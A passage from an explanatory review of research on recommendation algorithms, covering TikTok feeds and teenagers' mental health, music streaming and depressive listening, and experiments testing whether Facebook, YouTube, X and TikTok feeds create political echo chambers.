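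Harmful content could also follow content that seemed supportive. One young woman kept engaging with a trend in which people showed tattoos over old self-harm scars, until her feed began to show fresh injuries. She pressed "not interested" and stopped watching. The eating disorder data showed a similar overlap between recovery videos and harmful ones.

Milton and colleagues (2023) had found a similar mixture in interviews with TikTok users. According to the University of Minnesota's *How is TikTok affecting our mental health?*, many participants found a sense of community and self-discovery on TikTok that they had not found on other platforms. They also found mental health information helpful, until the feed showed them so much of it that it became distressing. They said the "Not interested" button made no difference. The British teenagers were less negative about such tools, but described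 them as slow and inconsistent. Many of Milton's participants took breaks from TikTok or left it because of the stress, so a survey of current users would miss some of the people TikTok affected most.

Adults with eating disorders also report both support and harm. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 people in the UK with a current or past eating disorder. Some felt bombarded by diet and fitness advertisements after engaging with content about eating disorders, and some found that recovery posts led them to compare themselves with others. But many used the platforms for practical advice and encouragement. They blocked upsetting content, unfollowed accounts, reported advertisements and saved helpful messages for difficult moments.

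These people can describe what they saw and how it felt, but they can only infer why a video appeared. A teenager may attribute a video to one careless pause when TikTok was showing it to everybody that day. The British team also recruited partly through mental health organisations, so its participants may have had more trouble with their feeds than most teenagers. The team did not record who had a diagnosis.

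### Selection and amplification

Selection and amplification both produce a correlation between feeds and symptoms. In selection, people with symptoms watch or look for more of a certain kind of content than other people do, and their feeds reflect that. In amplification, the system exaggerates this difference, so they receive more of the content than their own interest would explain.

The rule from the two-topic loop shows how hard they are to tell apart. Suppose two people start with feeds in which 4% of the videos are sad. The one with depressive symptoms finishes 60% of the sad videos and the other finishes 40%. Both finish half of everything else. If the system sets each topic's share in proportion to its watch time, after three rounds sad videos make up 6.7% of the first person's feed and 2.1% of the other's. The person with symptoms finishes sad videos 1.5 times as often but now receives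 3.2 times as many.

The same two feeds could arise without amplification if the person with symptoms wanted 3.2 times as many sad videos and the system supplied them. A researcher with only the list of recommended videos and a symptom score could not tell the difference. The two explanations also overlap, because amplification in this example requires the person to select sad videos to some degree, even if only by pausing on them slightly longer.

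The media people choose may depend on the kind of distress they have. Research on college students described in *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026) found that lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, while those with depression or anxiety tended to choose media that might improve their mood. The same recommender could therefore reinforce loneliness in some users and offer others some relief from depression.

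Researchers could measure selection on its own by showing everyone the same random set of videos and recording how long each person watches. Because the videos wouldn't depend on anyone's past behaviour, differences in watch time would come from the viewers. Leung's team already had a set of videos from new accounts, and repeating their experiment but letting participants skip videos would come close to this design.

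Researchers could then measure amplification by having automated accounts replay each participant's viewing history, as Amnesty did with its researcher's history on TikTok, and collecting the next recommendations. If a participant spent 10% of their watch time on sad videos in the random set, but sad videos filled 25% of the recommendations, the system would be amplifying that person's interest. The comparison would need to account for how many sad videos each set contained to begin with.

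Neither measurement shows whether the feed makes symptoms worse. To find that out, researchers need to follow the same people over time, but most have tracked how much people use social media rather than what they see. A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents found that compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence (reported by Dolan, 2026, in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*). But compulsive use can involve any kind of content, from sad videos to football.

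Researchers in newer projects pay more attention to content. UT Arlington's *Can social media predict teen health risks?* (2025) describes a plan to ask teenagers every day for six weeks what they see and share on social media and how they feel, then contact them again after 12 months. Researchers can then compare each teenager's answers over time. If a teenager's mood tends to fall after days with more distressing content, and not only before them, the content is a more plausible cause.

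Timing still can't rule out events outside the feed, such as an argument with a friend. To rule those out, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to feeds with a smaller share of sad videos, leave other people's feeds unchanged, and compare the two groups' symptoms over several months.

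## Music streaming, listening history and low mood

Researchers can compare people's symptoms with the music they play more easily than with their video feeds, because listeners can share their streaming histories and Spotify has published scores for how happy tracks sound. But repetition is harder to interpret in music, since people replay favourite songs even when no algorithm recommends them.

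### How music services learn

A music service learns from what people play, how long they listen, what they skip and what they save. It can also learn from playlists which songs go together. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes how Spotify used more than 850 million playlists to build a kind of map that places songs close together if they often share a playlist. A user's "taste profile" is the average position of the songs they have played. If someone plays songs that other people put in break-up playlists, their profile will therefore be closer to other break-up songs, even if the system has no label for sadness.

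Spotify's "daylist" also matches music to the time of day. The Conversation gives the example of a mix titled "lo-fi anti-folk wednesday early morning". *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE* (2024) used the listening histories of about 7,000 users of Deezer, a French streaming service, to predict whether they regularly listened while waking up, working or falling asleep. If someone plays sad songs late at night, a system that learns such routines could offer more sad songs at that hour.

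The sound of a track provides further information. Valence is a score for how happy or positive it sounds, and researchers often combine it with a score for energy:

| | Low valence | High valence |
|---|---|---|
| High energy | Anger | Happiness |
| Low energy | Sadness | Tenderness |

These scores describe the song, not the listener's reaction. Spotify has shared them with outside researchers, but that doesn't show how much the scores influence its recommendations.

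Listeners can tell a streaming service what they want directly by choosing a mood playlist or writing a prompt. Ohio University's *Convenient personalization or death of organic discovery?* (2026) describes Spotify's Prompted Playlists, which combine a request in the user's own words with their listening history and current musical trends. A user could ask for songs to cry to (mood-congruent choice) or songs to cheer them up (mood repair). If the service treats these plays like any others, songs played on one bad evening could also affect later recommendations.

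### Why familiar songs keep coming back

In *Breaking the Loop*, Google engineers Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) document a feedback loop on the YouTube Music homepage. The model that ranks the homepage constantly relearns from the past four weeks of its recommendations and how users responded. Familiar songs get more clicks, so the model ranks them higher and they get even more clicks, while new songs have no click history.

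The team tested six ways to weaken the loop, most of them for two weeks with millions of daily visitors per version. The simplest was to raise the scores of new releases just before the final ranking. Users saw many more new releases for a few days, but the number then fell back to normal. The model had learned that people rarely clicked on the extra songs, and other parts of the system demoted songs that users kept ignoring.

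The table shows the effects of four of the changes on how much people engaged with different kinds of music.

| Change | Releases from the past 7 days | Music new to the user | Homepage overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of new releases | No clear change | No clear change | −0.3% |
| Correct for position on the page | −3.4% | +4.7% | No clear change |
| Raise the scores of songs the model is unsure about | +3.3% | No clear change | No clear change |
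| Learn more from songs the model is unsure about | No clear change | −1.5% | −0.4% |

People click on the top item partly because it is at the top. To correct for this, the engineers trained an extra part of the model to estimate the effect of position, then left that part out when ranking songs. Users then engaged more with music they had never played, and with a slightly wider range of artists. New releases did worse, probably because new songs by famous artists had benefited from the bias toward top positions.

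When the engineers added the part that estimates uncertainty but didn't use its estimates, engagement with the newest releases still rose by 5.3%, and they don't know why.

A service can therefore weaken the loop without obvious harm to itself, but different fixes add different kinds of variety. None of these measures would detect a change in mood, and a listener could get dozens of unfamiliar songs that are all sad. Two weeks is also a short time for taste to change. Samsun Knight argues that platforms' tests generally run for weeks or months while taste develops over years, and that this mismatch biases companies towards familiar music.

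### Whether recommendations narrow listening

The largest study of this question found that recommended listening is narrower than self-chosen listening. Anderson's team analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify subscribers in July 2019. For each person, they calculated how close the songs were to that person's average on Spotify's map:

similarity score = average of cos(θ) over all plays

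Here θ is the angle between a song's position and the listener's average position, measured from the centre of the map. A higher score means narrower listening. A person who plays only near-identical songs scores close to 1, and someone who splits their time equally between two songs at right angles to each other scores 0.71.

The vast majority of users had a higher score for recommended music than for music they found through searches, their own collections or other users' playlists. Users whose listening broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted away from recommendations.

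Anderson and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether recommendations cause narrower listening. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same, and search on their own when they want something different. If the recommender relies on a map similar to the study's, its choices will also look close together almost by definition. Recommended listening in the study also included playlists made by Spotify's staff, so the result is not purely about algorithms.

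Spotify has a commercial reason to care about varied listening. Among its least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left at a rate 30 percentage points above average over a year, while those with the broadest left at a rate 5 points above average. This may only mean that keen music fans both explore more and stay longer.

A French research project called Records separated algorithms from human editors. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, analysed a year of listening by 8,639 paying Deezer users in France, about 51 million plays. They measured variety as

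variety = number of different songs ÷ number of plays

so a score of 1 means that someone never repeated a song. They then sorted users by how they usually found their music.

| Main way of finding music | Share of users | Typical share of plays from algorithms | Average variety, calculated by hour of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely own choice | 62% | 2% | 0.28 |
| Mostly own choice | 19% | 23% | 0.38 |
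| Algorithms | 11% | 58% | 0.39 |
| Editors' playlists | 8% | 7% | 0.41 |

The people who relied least on recommendations repeated songs the most. Algorithms also tended to lead users to less popular artists, while editors' playlists led them to more popular ones. Most radio stations in the comparison were far more repetitive than any of the four groups, with variety scores below 0.10. However, heavy users of algorithms got less variety from the algorithms than from their other sources.

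Villermet and colleagues suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles", because the effect depends on the listener. *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?* (Koppe, 2021) reports that the project's researchers did not yet know what these listeners wanted or in what situations they used recommendations. That makes it hard to say whether the algorithm increased variety or attracted people who already wanted variety.

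The Spotify and Deezer results can both be true. A playlist of 100 different slow piano pieces gets a perfect score on Deezer's measure, because nothing repeats, but looks very narrow on Spotify's. The same is true of 100 different sad songs in one genre. Spotify's measure is therefore more relevant to mood, though it would also miss a playlist of sad songs from several genres.

Other studies compare people who use streaming with people who don't. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, matched streaming users with similar non-users in a 2018 French survey and found that the users had more varied tastes in music, films and television. The effect was much larger for television, and streaming widened the gap in variety between social groups. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who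 started using Spotify listened to more music and that, after adjusting for this increase, their listening became less alike. Both results are evidence against the idea that streaming as a whole narrows taste, but neither study isolates the effect of the recommender, because streaming services also give people a vast catalogue to search.

Outsiders can rarely check such findings. In a literature review for the UK government, *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) found very little public research on how real music recommenders work or affect listeners. Most studies used simulations on limited data, or company data that other researchers can't see. All the researchers on the Spotify study had ties to the company, and one researcher on the Deezer study worked for Deezer.

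### Listening histories and distress

Several studies have looked for signs of depression in people's music listening. In *Tag2Risk*, Surana, Goyal and colleagues (2020) examined six months of listening by 541 users of Last.fm, a website that logs the music people play. The users, 444 of them men, also completed a ten-question scale of psychological distress. The team classed the 142 people with high scores as at risk of depression and the 193 with low scores as not at risk.

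The team then looked at the tags, such as "lonely" or "miserable", that Last.fm users had given each person's favourite songs. They calculated a sadness score, which would be 1 if a person played only songs whose emotional tags were all sad. The median was 0.0117 in the at-risk group, nearly 30% higher than the other group's 0.0091, but sad tags were a tiny part of both groups' listening. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the 12 versions of the analysis, which varied the period, the number of songs and the way of classifying emotions.

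A computer model that used the tags to classify people as at risk or not at risk was right 66% of the time. Labelling everyone "not at risk" would have been right 58% of the time, so the tags are a poor way to identify who is at risk.

In a second paper on the same people, *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening*, Surana, Goyal and Alluri (2020) used Spotify's audio scores instead of tags. The two groups' music did not differ significantly in average tempo, loudness or six other features, or in the share of songs that sounded sad. Greater distress had small correlations with listening more often (0.16), repeating songs more within a session (0.16) and, after a session with a lot of sad-sounding music, playing a lot of it again in the next (0.10).

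The last correlation is consistent with a loop that keeps sad listening going, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in distress. A simpler explanation is that a bad mood lasting for days could lead someone to choose sad music each day. The researchers did not separate songs people picked from those an algorithm picked, so the recommender may not have contributed to the correlation.

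In 2020, a pilot study at the University of Bristol used Spotify histories donated by 98 students. The university's *Mood Music* (2024) reports that students with higher depression scores tended to listen to slower, more negative music, with less speech and fewer instrumental tracks. Students who played more tracks had more depression and anxiety and lower wellbeing.

In both sets of results, more distressed people play more music, but the findings on what they play are less consistent. In the Last.fm audio scores, the at-risk group's music had slightly more speech, not less, and a larger share of sad-sounding songs, but neither difference was statistically significant. A study of 98 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or stronger, well above any in the Last.fm histories, so some of these differences may be chance.

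The Bristol team measured mood only once. Music habits also changed during the 2020 lockdown, and the lockdown could have affected the students' mental health. In a 2024 follow-up, 171 students answered short mood surveys four times a day. Their answers, combined with their Spotify histories, could show whether sad music tends to come before a drop in mood, after it, or both.

People's own reports of how they use music are more closely related to distress than their listening histories are. The Last.fm users also completed a questionnaire about unhealthy uses of music, such as avoiding other people, dwelling on bad thoughts and ending up feeling worse. Their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with distress, more than three times the strongest correlation in the second paper's listening data. Some of this reflects overlap between the two measures, because a person who is miserable will probably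 report feeling miserable after music too. But the result supports the view of Vinoo Alluri, one of the researchers, who told her university, IIIT Hyderabad, that how people listen matters more than what they listen to.

### Stress after different kinds of music

A study of Twitter users suggests that the same music may be associated with different reactions in people with different diagnoses. In *Music Listening, Mental Health, and Stress*, Abadeh, Noorian and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,264 users who had posted links to songs on Spotify, Apple Music or SoundCloud. Some had tweeted about having a diagnosis, including 1,270 with depression, 500 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 277 with bipolar disorder. The researchers estimated stress from social media data and compared these users with similar people who had not mentioned a diagnosis.

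An hour after listening to pop music, users with depression had 23.5% more stress than their matched controls. Those with PTSD showed a 33% increase after half an hour, while those with anxiety or bipolar disorder showed no significant change. Low-valence (negative-sounding) songs were associated with delayed rises in stress of 14% in users with depression and 25% in those with bipolar disorder. Happy-sounding songs were not associated with a significant rise in any group.

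These figures are much larger than those from the listening histories, but they don't show that the songs caused stress. People may post a sad song because something has just gone wrong, in which case their stress would have risen without the song. Posted songs are also an unusual sample of listening, since people play most songs without telling anyone. The diagnoses come from the users' own tweets.

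Abadeh and colleagues used their results to build a trial recommender that favours songs associated with less stress. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 ÷ the position of the first suitable song in each list. The new system scored 0.354 and the comparison system 0.18, roughly the difference between the first suitable song appearing third and appearing fifth or sixth. This tests ranking and doesn't show that people who follow the recommendations feel calmer. If stress led people to post sad songs, avoiding those songs might not reduce their stress.

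### Why people with depression choose sad music

Psychologists disagree about why people with depression tend to prefer sad music. Millgram and colleagues (2015) found that depressed students skipped fewer sad pictures, and found a similar pattern with music. They interpreted this as a sign that people with depression sometimes manage their emotions in a way that maintains their sadness. Yoon and colleagues (2020) also found a preference for sad music, but reported that participants with depression chose it because it calmed them.

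Sad music is usually slow and quiet, so someone who wants calm may end up with a sad song without wanting the sadness. Researchers can separate the two motives by also offering music that is calm but positive, and music that is negative but loud. Only people who want calm should also like the calm, positive songs.

The Last.fm tags slightly support the interpretation of calm. In some analyses, the at-risk group also had higher scores for tenderness, a gentle and positive emotion, with medians of 0.127 and 0.119. But the paper suggests this may be a sign that people at risk swing between positive and negative states while staying low in energy.

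A listener can have both motives, and neither determines how the music affects them. A sad song might calm someone for ten minutes and also keep their mind on a break-up for the rest of the evening. Arens and Stangier's participants gave a third motive, which was to feel like themselves.

Research on rumination suggests how sad music could do harm. For *Help! I need some music!* (2023), Singh, Vaswani and colleagues collected 2,788 post titles about music from a Reddit forum on depression, along with 150 songs shared there and in a related forum. They judged from the accompanying comments whether people were using each song in a healthy or unhealthy way. Songs in the unhealthy group had lower valence, and their lyrics contained less optimism, more blame and more references to the self.

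That doesn't mean these songs made anyone worse. The team sorted them using a questionnaire in which dwelling on bad feelings counts as unhealthy, and people who want to dwell on bad feelings will naturally pick bleak songs. The forums were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check who had depression.

Singh and colleagues also describe experiments and interviews that found both benefits and harms from listening to music. People with depression often use music to try to feel better, but it brings back more negative memories for them than for others. In an experiment, Schäfer and colleagues made people feel lonely and then let them choose music. Both comforting songs that matched their mood and happy songs that distracted them relieved the loneliness. In focus groups run by Garrido and colleagues, music could help or harm whether or not it matched a person's mood.

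One person plays a sad song to calm down, another to feel understood, and a third because they can't stop thinking about an ex. These plays look much the same in a recommender's data, and each one raises its estimate of how much the listener will like similar songs. Hearing more of those songs might comfort the first two people but prolong the third person's bad mood.

### How to test a music recommender

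The Last.fm, Bristol and Twitter researchers measured distress or stress without changing a recommender, and the YouTube Music engineers, who did change one, did not report anyone's mood. The claim that music services deepen depression through a feedback loop is therefore an inference from separate findings. The listening studies don't show that an algorithm supplied the sad songs.

A randomised trial could test the claim directly. Researchers would recruit people who stream music every day and have some depressive symptoms, then limit the share of sad-sounding songs recommended to a random half of them. Searches and personal playlists would work as usual. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) offers a partial model. The study recruited Spotify users who listened for over an hour a day but seldom played electronic music, and examined how recommendations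 in that genre affected them.

The choice of participants matters a lot because most people pick most of their own music. Only 14% of plays in the Deezer study came from algorithms. Suppose 30% of recommended songs are sad and the trial halves that to 15%. The share of sad songs in an average listener's overall listening would fall by only about two percentage points (0.14 × 15), compared with almost nine for those who relied mainly on algorithms (0.58 × 15). These figures assume that people don't change what they choose for themselves, but someone who misses their sad songs could search for them.

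The researchers would need to log what the service offered and what each person played, and ask about mood several times a day, as in the Bristol follow-up. They would also need to check that the limit kept working, since YouTube Music's system cancelled out a boost for new releases within days. A depression questionnaire at the start, after two months and several months later would show whether any changes lasted. Detecting a difference as small as 0.1 SD would again take about 1,570 people per group.

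If the loop does harm, people who get fewer sad recommendations should have better moods and, later, fewer symptoms. If sad music mostly calms people, the limit could make them feel worse, so participants should be able to switch it off. The average effect could also be close to zero because the limit helps people who ruminate but bothers those who find sad songs soothing. The researchers should therefore ask everyone before the trial why they listen to sad music, and compare results by reason.

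## Whether algorithms create political and news echo chambers

Researchers have tested the filter bubble claim more thoroughly in politics than in any other field. In several experiments, they changed what thousands of real users saw and then asked them what they believed, whereas most studies of sad videos and songs are observational.

### Early studies of exposure to news

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Getting news through social networks and search engines was associated with greater ideological distance between readers, but also with more exposure to news from the political side each reader preferred less.

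Social media can move people's news diets further apart while also showing them more from the side they dislike. For example, if two people who read only the same middle-of-the-road newspaper start getting their news through social media, one might get 80% left-wing and 20% right-wing articles, and the other the reverse. Their news diets now differ more than before, but each person also sees more articles from the side they dislike. Flaxman and colleagues found that the effects were fairly modest, and that most people went directly to the home pages of their favourite, usually mainstream, news outlets.

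Facebook researchers Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) wrote in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* that the company's research ran counter to fears of echo chambers. In their data, users' friends, the feed algorithm and users' own clicks together reduced exposure to news from the other side by more than 25% for conservatives and nearly 50% for liberals, compared with a random selection. These totals don't show how much the algorithm contributed, because they also include the effects of people's own choices about friends and clicks.

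A later study followed political news links through the same stages for 208 million US Facebook users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in the links they saw than in those they could have seen, and less still in those they clicked on or shared. Pages and groups separated the audiences more than friends did. But these links made up only about 4% of what users saw, and none of these studies measured users' beliefs.

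### Changing Facebook feeds during an election

Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with academics to run experiments on live feeds from late September to late December 2020, before and after the US presidential election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

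In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but, for about half of 23,377 users, lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. They identified these sources with a Facebook model that scores each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score is the average for the people who follow it or share its content. They classed users who scored above 0.5 as conservative and the rest as liberal, but counted sources between 0.4 and 0.6 as neither.

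The table shows how each change affected the average Facebook feed. "Cross-cutting" sources are those on the opposite side from the user.

| | Ordinary algorithm | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Like-minded posts per cross-cutting post | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

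Turning off the algorithm barely changed the balance. Users still saw 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one, because their friends, pages and groups posted roughly that mix. On this measure, Facebook in 2020 looked more like an echo chamber that users had built than a filter bubble, although the algorithm may have helped them find some of those pages and groups.

Only about one in five US adults who used Facebook at least monthly got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, so most were not in a complete echo chamber.

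Neither experiment detectably changed political attitudes. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on opinions about issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (liking one's own party and disliking the other). Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, and seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 SD. The eighth measure was how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. The estimated effect on it was 0.056 SD, which was not significant and was in the opposite direction to what critics of echo chambers would expect. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes and found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup comparisons.

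The change in political content was smaller than it appears in the table. Like-minded content includes everything posted by like-minded sources, even a cousin's birthday photo, and only 6.9% of what the typical user saw was political. The average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day. If 6.9% were political and 55% of those came from like-minded sources, about ten were like-minded political posts. The experiment cut like-minded posts by about 36%, so a participant saw perhaps three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day. The number was probably a little higher, because participants saw more of this content than most users.

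People who got fewer like-minded posts partly made up for the change, because they were more likely to like, comment on or share the ones they did see.

In another of these experiments, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Polarisation again stayed the same, but participants knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Iyer notes that the loss of knowledge was clear among the participants, but not after the team weighted the results to represent Facebook users in general.

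The newest of the 2020 experiments, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published falsehoods by about 70%. It found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of this content.

Exposure to these sources was very uneven. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that they supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content seen from pages and groups. The experiment's estimates were less precise for heavy users.

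### YouTube with and without the user's choices

Hosseinmardi et al. separated YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices with "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that copy a real person and then stop copying.

Four bots each watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage. The team repeated this for 125 histories, of which 93 leaned heavily towards far-right videos and 32 were centrist.

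The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A separate test with far-left viewing histories gave similar results.

The team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when viewing habits change. After watching 30 far-right videos, some bots switched to centrist ones. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer history of far-right viewing made the homepage slower to adjust, but not the sidebar.

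These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content and misinformation. The bots also watched months' worth of videos in two or three days. A harder problem is that the design treats whatever a person watched next as that person's own preference, even if years of recommendations had helped create a taste for far-right videos.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Some people got three recommendations that agreed with the video they had just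 watched and one that disagreed, while the others got two of each.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but almost all the effects on their opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. In the third experiment, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

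Over several videos, the slant averaged less than three out of four because the recommendations followed the latest video, not the first one. Suppose someone starts with a liberal video and then picks at random from the recommendations. The chance of a liberal video is 75% for the first pick, 62.5% for the second (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), 56% for the third and 53% for the fourth. The average over the four picks is 62%, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations.

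Slanted recommendations raised the share of videos viewers chose that favored their own side by about 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of an extra video for liberals and half of one for conservatives. An effect this small probably didn't change many minds about gun control.

Liu and colleagues argue that their sessions, which averaged 23 minutes, were long by the standards of such research. The other persuasion experiments they reviewed had a median exposure of 101 seconds, and some found strong effects. But those experiments typically compare people who saw a message with people who didn't, while most of the videos in Liu and colleagues' study would have been the same with either kind of recommendation.

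In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage and could not choose what came next. Moderates who watched a conservative sequence ended up with more conservative views than those who watched a liberal one. Making the videos steadily more extreme had no detectable additional effect, although the rabbit hole theory predicts that it would shift views further.

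### Larger effects on X and TikTok

The clearest evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed.

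| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved a combined measure of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations to the right, while turning it off had no clear effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm answered much like people who had used it all along.

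The team's explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did (11% compared with 27%) and more from political activists (27% compared with 22%). People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Anyone who then returned to the chronological feed would still see those activists' posts, because that feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows.

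This effect of the algorithm isn't much like a filter bubble, because the algorithm showed Democrats slightly more from the other side. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their feeds with the algorithm and 5.4% without it. The algorithm pushed everyone's feed in the same direction, though the change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

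The main result comes from a comparison of only about 1,200 people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were slightly older and more educated than the rest, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to be in control. X's owner and priorities may also have influenced what the algorithm promoted, so another platform could have a different effect or none.

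Another experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), moved hostile posts up or down people's feeds, and this did change how they felt about the other party.

New evidence from TikTok covers exposure but not belief. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave each account a contested topic and, in most cases, a side. A language model judged from each video's description and audio transcript whether it matched the account's interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that did. Most accounts also did this for cooking videos, as a neutral comparison.

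When accounts began by watching equal numbers of videos on cooking and on their contested topic, cooking videos soon made up most of what they received. A second group of 32 accounts began by watching only videos on the contested topic, but still watched any cooking videos that came up later. The table shows how many videos on the contested topic they received over 15 days.

| Topic | Videos received by eight accounts |
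|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat-earth claims | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

For accounts interested in US politics, the topic filled 60% to 80% of the feed after the first day and stayed high. TikTok mostly showed these accounts content from their own side. For accounts interested in climate change or vaccines, it replaced almost all content on the topic with cooking. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both very popular. TikTok may deliberately limit topics that attract misinformation, but an outside audit can't confirm that.

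Four more accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics equally. The political videos in their feeds leaned heavily left, and the average score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over time, on a scale where −1 means entirely left-leaning. If the score is the difference between the two sides' shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the total. Earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos. The difference may reflect the news in January 2026 rather than a lasting bias, but four accounts are too few to tell.

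So a TikTok feed can become strongly one-sided for a user who consistently watches political videos from one side.

### How critics explain the null results

Critics of the Facebook and YouTube experiments argue that the experiments tested too small a change, for too short a time, on people whom algorithms had already influenced. These critics don't usually dispute the measurements.

Three months is short compared with the years over which people form political views. Suppose a one-sided feed polarises people by 0.02 SD every three months, which the Facebook experiment could easily have missed. If nothing fades, the total after five years is 0.4 SD (20 × 0.02). If half of the accumulated effect fades every three months, it never exceeds 0.04 SD:

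limit = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.04

The null results are compatible with both because they don't show how long an effect lasts. They leave a slow build-up possible but aren't evidence that one occurs.

Adults may also have firmer views than teenagers. Participants in the Facebook and Instagram experiments were all at least 18, and those in the X study averaged about 50. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed by age or by how long people had used Facebook, which weakens this objection for adults. But their finding does not cover 14-year-olds who are forming political views for the first time.

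People whose feed is changed on one platform still use other media. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Their friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence what those friends posted and shared. Nyhan and colleagues make a similar point about television and conversation, and add that persuasion is especially difficult during a heated election.

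The X study gives the most support to the argument about the baseline. Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm's main effect comes early, through the accounts people start to follow, turning it off later would reveal very little of that effect. Nyhan and colleagues also only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and they note that increasing it might have a larger effect.

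Experiments in which people stop using a platform remove the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it before the 2020 election slightly reduced support for Trump, but that effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

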